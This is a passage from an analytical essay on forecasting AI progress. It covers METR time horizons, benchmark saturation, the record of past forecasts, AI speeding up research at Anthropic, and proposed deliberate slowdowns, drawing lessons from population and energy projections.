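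The definition of a time horizon can change which trend fits best. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares a constant doubling time with a hyperbola, using a statistic that penalises the hyperbola for its extra parameter. On METR's 50% horizon, the two nearly tie, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. When the post instead defines the horizon as the longest task at which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers, the hyperbola gets a weight of 0.99 and reaches infinity in September 2026.

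The second result depends on weak human performance. The curve fitted to METR's testers puts their success rate at only 22% on 16-hour tasks and about 3% on month-long ones, and METR thinks they had too little incentive to finish. A model that outperformed them at every task length might not outperform a motivated professional.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing scale gives a good answer to whether progress is accelerating. Answering that requires a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree represents the same change in temperature. A tenfold increase in task length may be a small improvement at one point on the scale and a large one at another.

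In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks of two to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any more difficult for the models. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

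The best models crossed the easy stretch of the scale between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so the scale may account for some of the apparent acceleration. But growth stayed fast afterwards, which the easy stretch can't explain. Time horizons rose from 5.3 hours with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to about 40 hours a year later, which is 2.9 doublings, or one every four months.

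There is also a theoretical argument for acceleration. An AI that could do anything people can do would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, which constant doubling can never reach. Cotra (2026) gives a more concrete reason in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long project usually consists of smaller pieces that teams routinely split up. If models can do each piece and keep good records, they may go from week-long to year-long projects without much further improvement.

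Cotra doubts that dividing long projects into smaller tasks will fully work, since dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months. METR tries to exclude tasks that are easy to split. For example, it counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Still, forecasters can't ignore the possibility that long projects can be split this way. METR notes that the AI Futures Project's model puts the first fully automated programmer anywhere from 2028 to 2050, depending on how strongly growth accelerates.

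### Dated forecasts and their outcomes

Some forecasts of benchmark scores can also now be checked against results. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and the best model at the time solved about 7% of them. The forecasters' median prediction for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the actual best score was 50.3%, a level they had not expected until 2025.

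Two of the four results, including the one for MATH, fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Progress was also faster than they expected on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, where they predicted 57% and the best model scored 67.5%. They overestimated progress only on a test of whether image classifiers can resist deliberate attempts to fool them. Steinhardt said his own guesses would have been further off.

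The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022, asking AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) to predict results up to mid-2025. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the outcomes that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
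| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters gave three of the four results a probability below 10%, and the experts gave one result a probability that low, so these results fell outside each group's 80% intervals. The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad gold medal was 2035, ten years too late, and the experts' was 2030, five years too late.

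AI experts' forecasts were closer to the actual results than superforecasters' were, which may mean that knowledge of the field helped. It may also be that AI experts tend to expect fast progress and happened to be asked during a period of it. We can't tell which explanation is right from four related questions.

Forecasts made in 2025 missed in the other direction. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. That was a scenario rather than his median forecast. GPT-5, the best model at the time, had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. An eight-hour horizon arrived about six months later, if METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is right.

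*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, projected a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the end of August. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the best score was about 75%, up from 64% when the scenario came out. The projected score was 13% too high, but the projected gain of 21 points was nearly twice the actual gain of 11. According to the same discussion, an accelerating curve from the scenario put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. The best models were still under one hour on METR's tasks.

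Progress soon proved faster than these misses might have suggested. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Extending the long-run trend would have given a little under 20 hours, but she went higher because recent growth looked faster.

Seven weeks later she called this much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and it had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once. Other AI agents had written a web browser and a compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. Her new guess was more than 100 hours by the end of 2026, if anyone could measure it.

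METR's November result of about 40 hours is at the upper edge of her original range and well below her correction. At the latest growth rate, it would rise to only a little over 50 hours by the end of December. METR's figure is rough, and newer models may do better than GPT-6 Astra, so her correction could still prove right. But the correction relied partly on a measurement with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which some METR staff thought at the time was inflated by noise. It may turn out to be further off than her first forecast, which was too low.

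Other forecasts were also too low. One group measured time horizons for models that have to answer without first writing out their reasoning. With data up to April 2026, its median forecast was that this horizon would pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is probably already 15 to 40 minutes. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 as companies ran out of room to expand reinforcement learning. There was little sign of that by November 2026, though the prediction also covers 2027.

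Only some of these forecasts came with intervals or probabilities. Two of four results fell inside the 90% intervals from Steinhardt's forecasters, and one of four fell inside the superforecasters' 80% intervals. Cotra's result is on the edge of a 60% interval. In total, three or four of the nine results fell inside, depending on how Cotra's is counted. Replacing the superforecasters' intervals with the experts' raises the total to five or six. If the intervals had been well calibrated, about seven or eight results would have fallen inside.

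Nine results is a small sample, and most of them reflect the same rapid improvement of language models, especially in mathematics. They suggest that forecasters' ranges were too narrow, but can't establish by how much. The direction of the error has also varied. Forecasts made in 2021 and 2022 were mostly too low, some prominent ones from 2025 were too high, and several from 2026 were too low again.

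### Saturation

Scores on most benchmarks can't exceed 100%, so growth must slow as they approach it. They can approach that limit quickly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, the best model in the benchmark's original January 2025 paper answered 8% correctly. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools such as web search.

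That is a gain of three percentage points a month. Extended in a straight line, the score would reach 100% in the summer of 2027 and then rise to impossible values. It makes more sense to extrapolate the odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{s}{100 - s}$$

where $s$ is the score in percent. The odds rose from 0.087 to 2.88, or 33-fold, which means that they doubled about every 4.4 months. If they keep doubling at that rate, the score will go from 74% to 85%, then to 92% and 96%. Each step takes the same time, but the gains shrink from 11 points to 7 and then 4. Someone looking only at the score could easily conclude that AI progress had stalled.

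The same arithmetic makes progress near the bottom of the scale look deceptively slow. Doubling the odds of a correct answer adds only one point to a score of 1% but 17 points to a score of 40%. Steinhardt's forecasters had this problem with MATH, since a score of 7% gave them little indication of how fast it could rise.

The 4.4-month figure is only illustrative. The 2025 model had no tools, so part of the increase came from giving the later model more help. Some benchmarks also have wrong answers in their keys, which makes scores level off below 100%. METR gives the example of a benchmark where scores can't exceed 98% because some tasks are faulty. A forecaster who extrapolated the odds towards 99% on such a benchmark would predict progress that it can't measure.

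Forecasters like time horizons partly because they have no upper limit. But METR calculates them from a limited set of tasks, and once a model solves most of the longest ones, the results no longer show how much longer a task it could handle. The interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 reflected this saturation, even though the chart showed no flattening.

Developers respond to saturation by making harder tests, which creates another problem for extrapolation. The METR author says that his team, like most benchmark developers, mostly creates tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. The tasks in a new benchmark are therefore not a random sample of difficult work. If developers choose problems that look almost within reach, scores will rise quickly, regardless of how much models improve at the kinds of work they leave out.

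### High scores and real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and all the necessary information, and a computer can usually check the answer. Most jobs lack at least one of these. METR also bases its task times on people new to the project, who take longer than an employee who already knows the code. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can do a day of an experienced employee's work.

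The METR author lists further limitations. The horizon is similar for mathematics and software, but it was 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen and clicking. On one set of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job (a rough sign of how long it takes) had no relation to how often models succeeded. AI companies also train their models heavily on tasks that computers can grade, so any benchmark with automatic grading is likely to overstate the models' abilities.

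Many employers would also need far more than 50% reliability. On the curve described earlier, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours reaches 98% success only on tasks of about one minute. METR doesn't trust its curves at such high success rates, and estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 varied tasks at each length. Still, the example shows that the 50% horizon is a poor guide to performance on work in which mistakes are expensive.

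The browser and the compiler that impressed Cotra, however, were far beyond what the measured horizons suggested models could build. Both jobs have very precise specifications, so an AI agent can keep testing its work and fixing what fails. Models seem to do better than their horizon on work that is easy to check, and worse on work that requires judgement.

METR's November study tested models' judgement directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. There was some progress on evaluation design. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR has too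 few tasks of this kind to fit a trend.

Epoch AI got a similar result when it tested models on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave real tasks from the organisation to six models, including the two at the top of its index of benchmark results. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of employees. This is good evidence that a model can lead a benchmark index without being good enough for a job at a research organisation. It is weaker evidence about how far the models have to go, because missing the standard could mean falling just short or failing completely.

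*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports the largest measured gap, using data that OpenAI and Google published about their employees' use of AI. At 80% success, the horizon on this internal work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam estimated that the METR horizons expected from the same models' scores on other benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

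Those expected horizons are extrapolations, and employees may give AI different kinds of tasks from the ones METR uses. Still, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its staff than on METR's original suite.

The effect on timelines depends on whether the gap between the benchmark and real-work horizons stays the same size. A factor of 33 is five doublings, which take 18 months at the latest growth rate. If the horizon on real work grows as fast as the one on benchmarks, a forecaster can extend METR's trend and add a year and a half. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the horizon extrapolated from benchmarks. If that continues, the delay will keep getting longer, and no fixed correction will be enough. Four months of data from one company are too little to tell which is happening.

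## Which lessons carry over to AI, and which do not?

Most causes of error in population and energy projections also affect AI timelines, but not to the same degree. A wrong starting value usually moves a projected AI date by months, while a wrong growth rate can move it by years. AI can also change its own growth rate by helping with AI research, which has no close precedent in population or energy.

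### Baseline error

Demographers' five-year projections went wrong mainly because their starting population figures were wrong. AI forecasters know their starting value much less precisely than a census bureau does. METR's time horizon estimates could be off by a factor of two, and the horizon on real work may be far shorter than on benchmarks.

Because AI improves so fast, an error in the starting value shifts a projected date very little. At the latest rate of improvement, overstating a time horizon by a factor of two makes the date 3.6 months too early, whereas for a population growing at 1% a year, overstating the starting value by 4% makes the date four years too early.

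Baseline error is more serious when it also distorts the growth rate. Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so outsiders work from outdated values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and then continued at its old pace. He thinks the data on unreleased models rule this out.

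Forecasters also don't know how much AI currently helps researchers, and that help directly affects the growth rate. METR (2026) tried to measure it in an experiment with open-source programmers using the AI tools of late 2025. Programmers who had taken part in an earlier study took about 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took only 4% less time. METR thought the true gain could be much larger, because the experiment missed some of the programmers and tasks that AI may have helped most. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that the existing data, mostly benchmark scores, may not show how far companies have automated their research.

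### Several drivers at once

EIA's projections of total energy use looked accurate as long as its errors in economic output and energy intensity cancelled, but in the 2003 edition those errors compounded. The errors in Cotra's 2020 projection of effective compute also compounded, because training compute and algorithmic efficiency both grew faster than she expected.

Errors in forecasts of AI's drivers will probably go in the same direction more often than not. Better models bring in revenue, companies spend it on computing power, and researchers use that power to run experiments that lead to better models. If investors lost confidence, spending, chip purchases and experiments would all slow together. A forecaster who treats these drivers as independent will overestimate how much the errors cancel out.

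Some errors do cancel, but only while the trends continue. Researchers often infer the gain from algorithms by dividing the total improvement by the growth in training compute. Suppose models improve as if effective compute had grown tenfold in a year, and a forecaster believes that training compute grew fivefold. The forecaster will then credit algorithms with a factor of two. If training compute actually grew 2.5-fold, algorithms contributed a factor of four. The two mistakes cancel in the product, so the forecaster still projects tenfold growth for the next year. But if training compute stopped growing, the forecaster would expect twofold growth and get fourfold. Predicting how a spending slump would affect AI progress therefore requires accurate estimates of each factor as well as the total.

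### Totals and parts

World population was much easier to project than the populations of individual countries, because errors for different countries partly offset each other. An index that combines many benchmarks has the same advantage over a single test. For example, OpenAI's pretraining loss broke sharply from its trend in 2026, but broader capability indexes did not. Tracking the best model from any company also makes the trend steadier, since one company may advance while another stalls.

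This helps less with a date for advanced AI, because an average can hide a missing skill. If a job requires ten skills and a model has nine, excelling at those nine won't make up for the tenth, so the date depends on the skill that develops last. METR found that time horizons for work on a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Even if both grew at the latest rate, screen work would be 19 to 24 months behind.

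Totals can also speed up when none of their parts do. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so growth in the total could speed up as Anthropic's share rose. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. Combined growth can't exceed tenfold a year unless one of the companies speeds up, so extrapolating the acceleration would soon produce forecasts that are too high.

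### Structural breaks

This lesson carries over most directly. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the time horizon grew about threefold a year before 2024 and at a rate of about tenfold a year in early 2026. A hundredfold increase takes a little over four years at the old rate and two years at the new one. A forecaster who notices that the rate has changed still doesn't know how long the new rate will last, as energy forecasters found after 1973.

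When a trend breaks, large projection errors appear much sooner in AI than in population or energy. Two years after the oil embargo, Dupree and West's energy projection was 12% too high. If AI's time horizon grows tenfold in a year instead of the projected threefold, the projection is 70% too low after 12 months. But forecasters should also be able to detect a large change in AI's growth rate within a year, even with noisy measurements. Demographers in the late 1960s needed years of birth statistics to tell whether fertility was really falling.

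### Should forecasters move their dates earlier?

AI forecasters have often been surprised by how fast models improved, and some people conclude that any published forecast date should be moved earlier. Events in late 2026 seem to support them. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected AI research to accelerate substantially. He also reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. METR then estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

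Forecasters responded by changing their dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast when a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers working without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast had been the earliest among them, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. After METR's report, they all thought it would probably happen in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists others who reconsidered, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 2030.

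The energy record is a reason not to move AI forecast dates by a fixed amount, because correcting EIA's electricity projections for their old bias would have made the later ones worse. AI forecasters have also erred in both directions. OpenAI's 2018 trend for training compute was too steep and some well-known forecasts for 2025 were too optimistic, but Greenblatt underestimated the speed-up in 2026. Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 will soon be another test. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gave it about a 6% chance.

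But past bias is sometimes a useful guide. Ten UN projections in a row assumed too high a world death rate, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) underestimated solar power in edition after edition. Bias lasts when its cause remains and forecasters haven't yet allowed for it. If forecasters in 2021 underestimated language models because they had little experience with them, that cause has mostly gone. If they underestimated progress in 2026 because they gave too little weight to AI's help with research, that help continues, but the newest forecasts account for it. Moving the AI Futures Project's new date earlier because the old one was too late would therefore correct for the same error twice.

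Cotra may have overcorrected in 2026. If the time horizon keeps growing at its latest rate, her January forecast will be about half the actual figure, and her revised forecast from March will be about double it or more.

A history of underestimates is a good reason to take early dates seriously, but it doesn't justify subtracting two years from every forecast.

### What is already fixed

About two-thirds of the people in a typical 20-year population projection are already alive when it is made. The nearest equivalent in AI is computing power under construction. A data centre takes a year or more to build and a chip factory several years, so forecasters can estimate roughly how much computing power companies will have in a year or two. They could also learn something from models that companies have trained but not released, if the companies shared the results.

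Existing chips are a guide to future AI computing capacity for a much shorter period than the existing population is a guide to future population, because new capacity quickly exceeds what was already there. If the world's AI computing capacity tripled every year, the chips running today would provide a third of it after one year and a ninth after two.

The number of chips also doesn't settle how fast AI will improve, because companies can use chips for work other than improving their models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that devotes 64% of its computing power to making models more capable. The company could reduce this share to 19% by serving more customers and doing more safety research, without switching off any chips.

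The level of ability already reached is the most firmly fixed part of an AI trend. A large fall is unlikely, because a company can keep using a model it has trained and researchers won't forget a better training method they have learned. But this doesn't produce further growth, as population momentum does when today's children become parents.

### AI that speeds up AI research

When models help researchers build better models, growth can raise the growth rate. If this goes far enough, an AI system could develop its own successor without human help, which is called recursive self-improvement. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it has not reached that point and that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable", but that AI is already speeding up its work.

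The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

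The published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, a baseline error that would exaggerate the acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

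Readers can't check most of the argument, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's conclusion still deserves weight, since its researchers saw the data and took no payment, but the public part alone would justify only a weaker claim. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) goes further in one respect, calling it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

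Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI would have to help researchers to double overall progress. Suppose training compute grows by $c$ doublings a year and algorithmic efficiency by $a$. If total progress doubles while training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve by

$$a' = 2(a + c) - c = 2a + c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{a'}{a} = 2 + \frac{c}{a}.$$

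Cotra thinks a factor of 2.5 to 3 is reasonable, which corresponds to $c$ between half of $a$ and all of it, but she uses 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. Better algorithms require both research labour, $L$, and computing power for experiments, $K$. If the two are equally important, the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to $L^{0.5}K^{0.5}$. Making progress 2 to 3 times faster with $K$ unchanged would then require 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so Cotra guesses that the true labour multiple is now about 10.

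Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, since programmers' estimates of their own speed-up have been unreliable in METR's experiments. Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), who works at METR, concluded more cautiously that coding tools alone have more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

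Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects to METR's 80% figure. Researchers who have ideas faster need more computing power to test them, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to increase computing power for experiments ($K$) along with labour ($L$). In the model Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to $L^{0.55}K^{0.45}$. If both inputs grew in proportion, labour would account for 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because experiments are a separate use of chips. The objection matters for forecasts because an acceleration that depends on ever more chips for experiments is easier to interrupt than one that comes from AI labour alone.

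It is harder to tell whether the acceleration will build on itself. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as it used to be, and each further "old year" of progress (the amount a year used to bring) multiplies the speed by $f$. The next old year then takes six months, the one after that takes $6/f$ months, and so on. The table shows how long ten old years would take.

| Speed multiplied by | Time for ten old years of progress |
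|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.4 years |
| 1 | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 2.2 years |
| 2 | 1 year |

When $f$ is below 1, good ideas become harder to find faster than AI makes researchers more productive. Cotra's warning that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year resembles the bottom row. One year of acceleration is far too little to estimate $f$. Before 1973, energy economists had the same difficulty estimating the response to prices, because prices had hardly moved.

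Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the feedback into three steps: better models provide more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better models. METR's report greatly strengthened his belief in the first step. On the second, he thinks the report rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would stop any large speed-up, but a shortage could still appear later. He therefore expects AI to take over AI research much sooner than he did before, but is only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating. METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted that analysis as well.

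In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated this kind of feedback in world population. They fitted an ever-steepening curve to about two thousand years of population estimates, and the curve reached infinity in November 2026. The growth rate had risen with population for centuries, but it peaked within a decade of their paper because birth rates fell. They could not have predicted when this would happen from a good fit to past data.

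### Energy demand or solar power?

Energy forecasters mostly overestimated demand but, in recent decades, underestimated solar and wind power. AI forecasters who compare AI to energy demand will therefore worry that the dates they predict are too early, while those who compare it to solar power will worry that their dates are too late.

Growth in AI's inputs resembles growth in energy demand. Dupree and West assumed that American energy use would keep growing at the post-war rate, and forecasters who extrapolate spending on training runs make the same kind of assumption. Companies have to pay for chips and electricity out of revenue or investment, and neither can outgrow the economy for long. Demand for a particular use can also saturate, as it did for air conditioning in California.

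AI's price and performance look more like those of solar power. As panels became cheaper, people bought more of them, and manufacturers used the larger market to make them cheaper still. The IEA repeatedly expected this cycle to slow down. The cost of a given level of AI performance is falling much faster than the cost of solar panels ever fell, and each drop makes new uses worthwhile.

But people who choose solar power as their comparison already know that it succeeded. Nuclear power was also a promising new technology until utilities stopped ordering reactors, and Lovins expected renewables to supply almost four times the share of American energy in 2000 that they actually did. Energy forecasters overestimated some new technologies and underestimated others, and sometimes made both errors about the same technology in different decades.

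Solar power is also a poor precedent for self-improvement, because cheaper panels created demand for more panels but could not be used to do the research that improves them. Ramez Naam foresaw the boom in solar power and batteries years before most people did, but he is sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) that AI improving itself will lead to an explosion. Someone can expect rapid progress to continue and still doubt that it will accelerate without limit.

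The solar comparison seems better for the next year or two, while companies can still spend more and many improvements come from better methods. The demand comparison becomes more important for forecasts of the 2030s, because they depend on whether companies can keep increasing their inputs.

### Deliberate slowing

Developers and governments could also slow AI down deliberately. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, urged the industry in September 2026 to improve its models more slowly. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. He also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

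The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI and favours a much longer slowdown, has estimated the effects. The table below shows its estimates for dangerous capabilities and for full automation of AI research, taken from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

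| Measure | What it delays | Median or estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
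| Research compute capped at 15% from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

The pretraining delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model understates the effect slightly. Waiting periods have a larger effect, but as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The last row is Larsen and Dean's own rough estimate for a limit on computing power used to make models more capable. All these figures come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so if the model is wrong about how fast AI research accelerates itself, most of them will be wrong too.

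On these estimates, Anthropic's actions so far hardly matter for a forecast. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares them to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. But much larger delays are possible. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes an AI Futures Project proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to make deliberate slowing possible. The statement says the technical and governance tools for this do not yet exist.

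The AI Futures Project's 2027 forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, much as EIA's reference case assumes that current laws stay in place. Readers can mistake either one for an unconditional forecast. A reader who wants an actual forecast of AI progress has to factor in the chance of a slowdown. For example, a one-in-five chance of a ten-year delay would probably move the median date only a little but would push the average date back by two years.

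AI forecasts, like energy forecasts, could affect the outcomes they predict. Predictions of dangerous AI within a year or two may persuade governments to act, and that action could help make the predictions wrong.

### Past cases or AI's own mechanisms?

Forecasters disagree about whether these comparisons should count for much. A reference class is a set of past cases that someone treats as similar to a new one. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor place AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They accept that such technologies transform societies, but reject the idea that AI is something like a separate, superintelligent species. Their later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds that "normal" does not mean predictable, which fits the energy record well.

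In response to Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI now does, Narayanan argued that people were skipping several steps. A company may delegate tasks to AI without fully automating them, automate tasks without automating the whole process, or automate the process without making faster progress. In programming, many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they release software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. He expects people to keep doing the work that is too hard to specify as a task, and so to keep limiting the overall pace. He also points out that science as a whole has slowed by most measures even as individual researchers became more productive, and that AI could make this worse if everyone relies on similar models that produce similar ideas.

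*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, bases its forecast on how AI research works instead of on past technologies. It predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and that the resulting models will overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. On this view, electricity is a poor guide to AI because it could not improve itself.

METR's assessment is evidence against one of Narayanan's doubts, since automation at Anthropic seems to have come with faster progress. It is much weaker evidence about what happens outside the company, because METR mostly measured tasks with clear answers. Narayanan had already allowed for part of this in a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), where he said that his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. Even then, he does not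 think any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. The two sides are therefore partly predicting different dates, one for when models gain certain capabilities and the other for when they change the economy.

People who prefer to forecast from past cases can point out that detailed models of energy use were often no better than simple ones. The AI Futures Project's dates are also very sensitive to its assumptions, and a single report moved them substantially. The group can fairly reply that forecasters should revise their forecasts when they get important new evidence, and that choosing a reference class is itself a judgement, since energy demand, solar power and nuclear power lead to different expectations.

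Past cases are better evidence of how often forecasters go wrong than of which way they will go wrong next. A specific argument about the mechanism can be better evidence of the direction, as it was when California's energy planners noticed that most homes already had air conditioning. The feedback from AI to AI research is a similar argument for expecting earlier dates. But nobody has yet measured how strong that feedback is, whereas the planners could count air conditioners.

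## How wide should the range around an AI date be?

A forecaster who extrapolates a trend to a single date hasn't said how wrong that date could be. The estimate below starts from a date based on METR's time horizon and adds the main sources of error one at a time. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Several inputs are judgements, and readers who disagree with one can change it and redo the arithmetic.

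### The date without any errors

The threshold is 167 hours, METR's figure for a month of full-time work, and the starting value is the time horizon of about 40 hours from Kinniment and colleagues. Going from 40 to 167 hours takes $\log_2(167/40) \approx 2.06$ doublings. At four months per doubling, close to the recent rate, models would reach the threshold in 8 months, in late July 2027. At seven months per doubling, the older long-run rate, they would reach it in 14 months, in February 2028.

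In May 2026, METR called its older measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so 16 hours is a more cautious starting point. The threshold is 3.4 doublings from there, which takes 14 months at the faster rate or 24 at the slower one. Counting from May 2026, that gives mid-2027 or spring 2028, so at the faster rate the two starting points give nearly the same date. The rest of the estimate starts from 40 hours and uses a doubling time of four months.

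### A wrong starting value

METR's usual error is about a factor of two in each direction. This shifts the date by one doubling time either way, so the range becomes late March to late November 2027.

The known biases in the starting value partly offset each other. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises time horizons by 28% to 47%, which would bring the date forward by about two months at most. The METR statistician's correction for overestimated long tasks lowers time horizons by about 30%, which would delay the date by two months.

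### A wrong growth rate

The growth rate is also uncertain, because forecasters have to estimate it from a short, noisy record. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how much this matters for technology trends. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, so it changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so a year of unusually fast progress leaves the technology ahead of its old trend line.

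If the forecaster estimates the average change from the last $m$ annual changes, the variance of the logarithmic error after $\tau$ years is approximately

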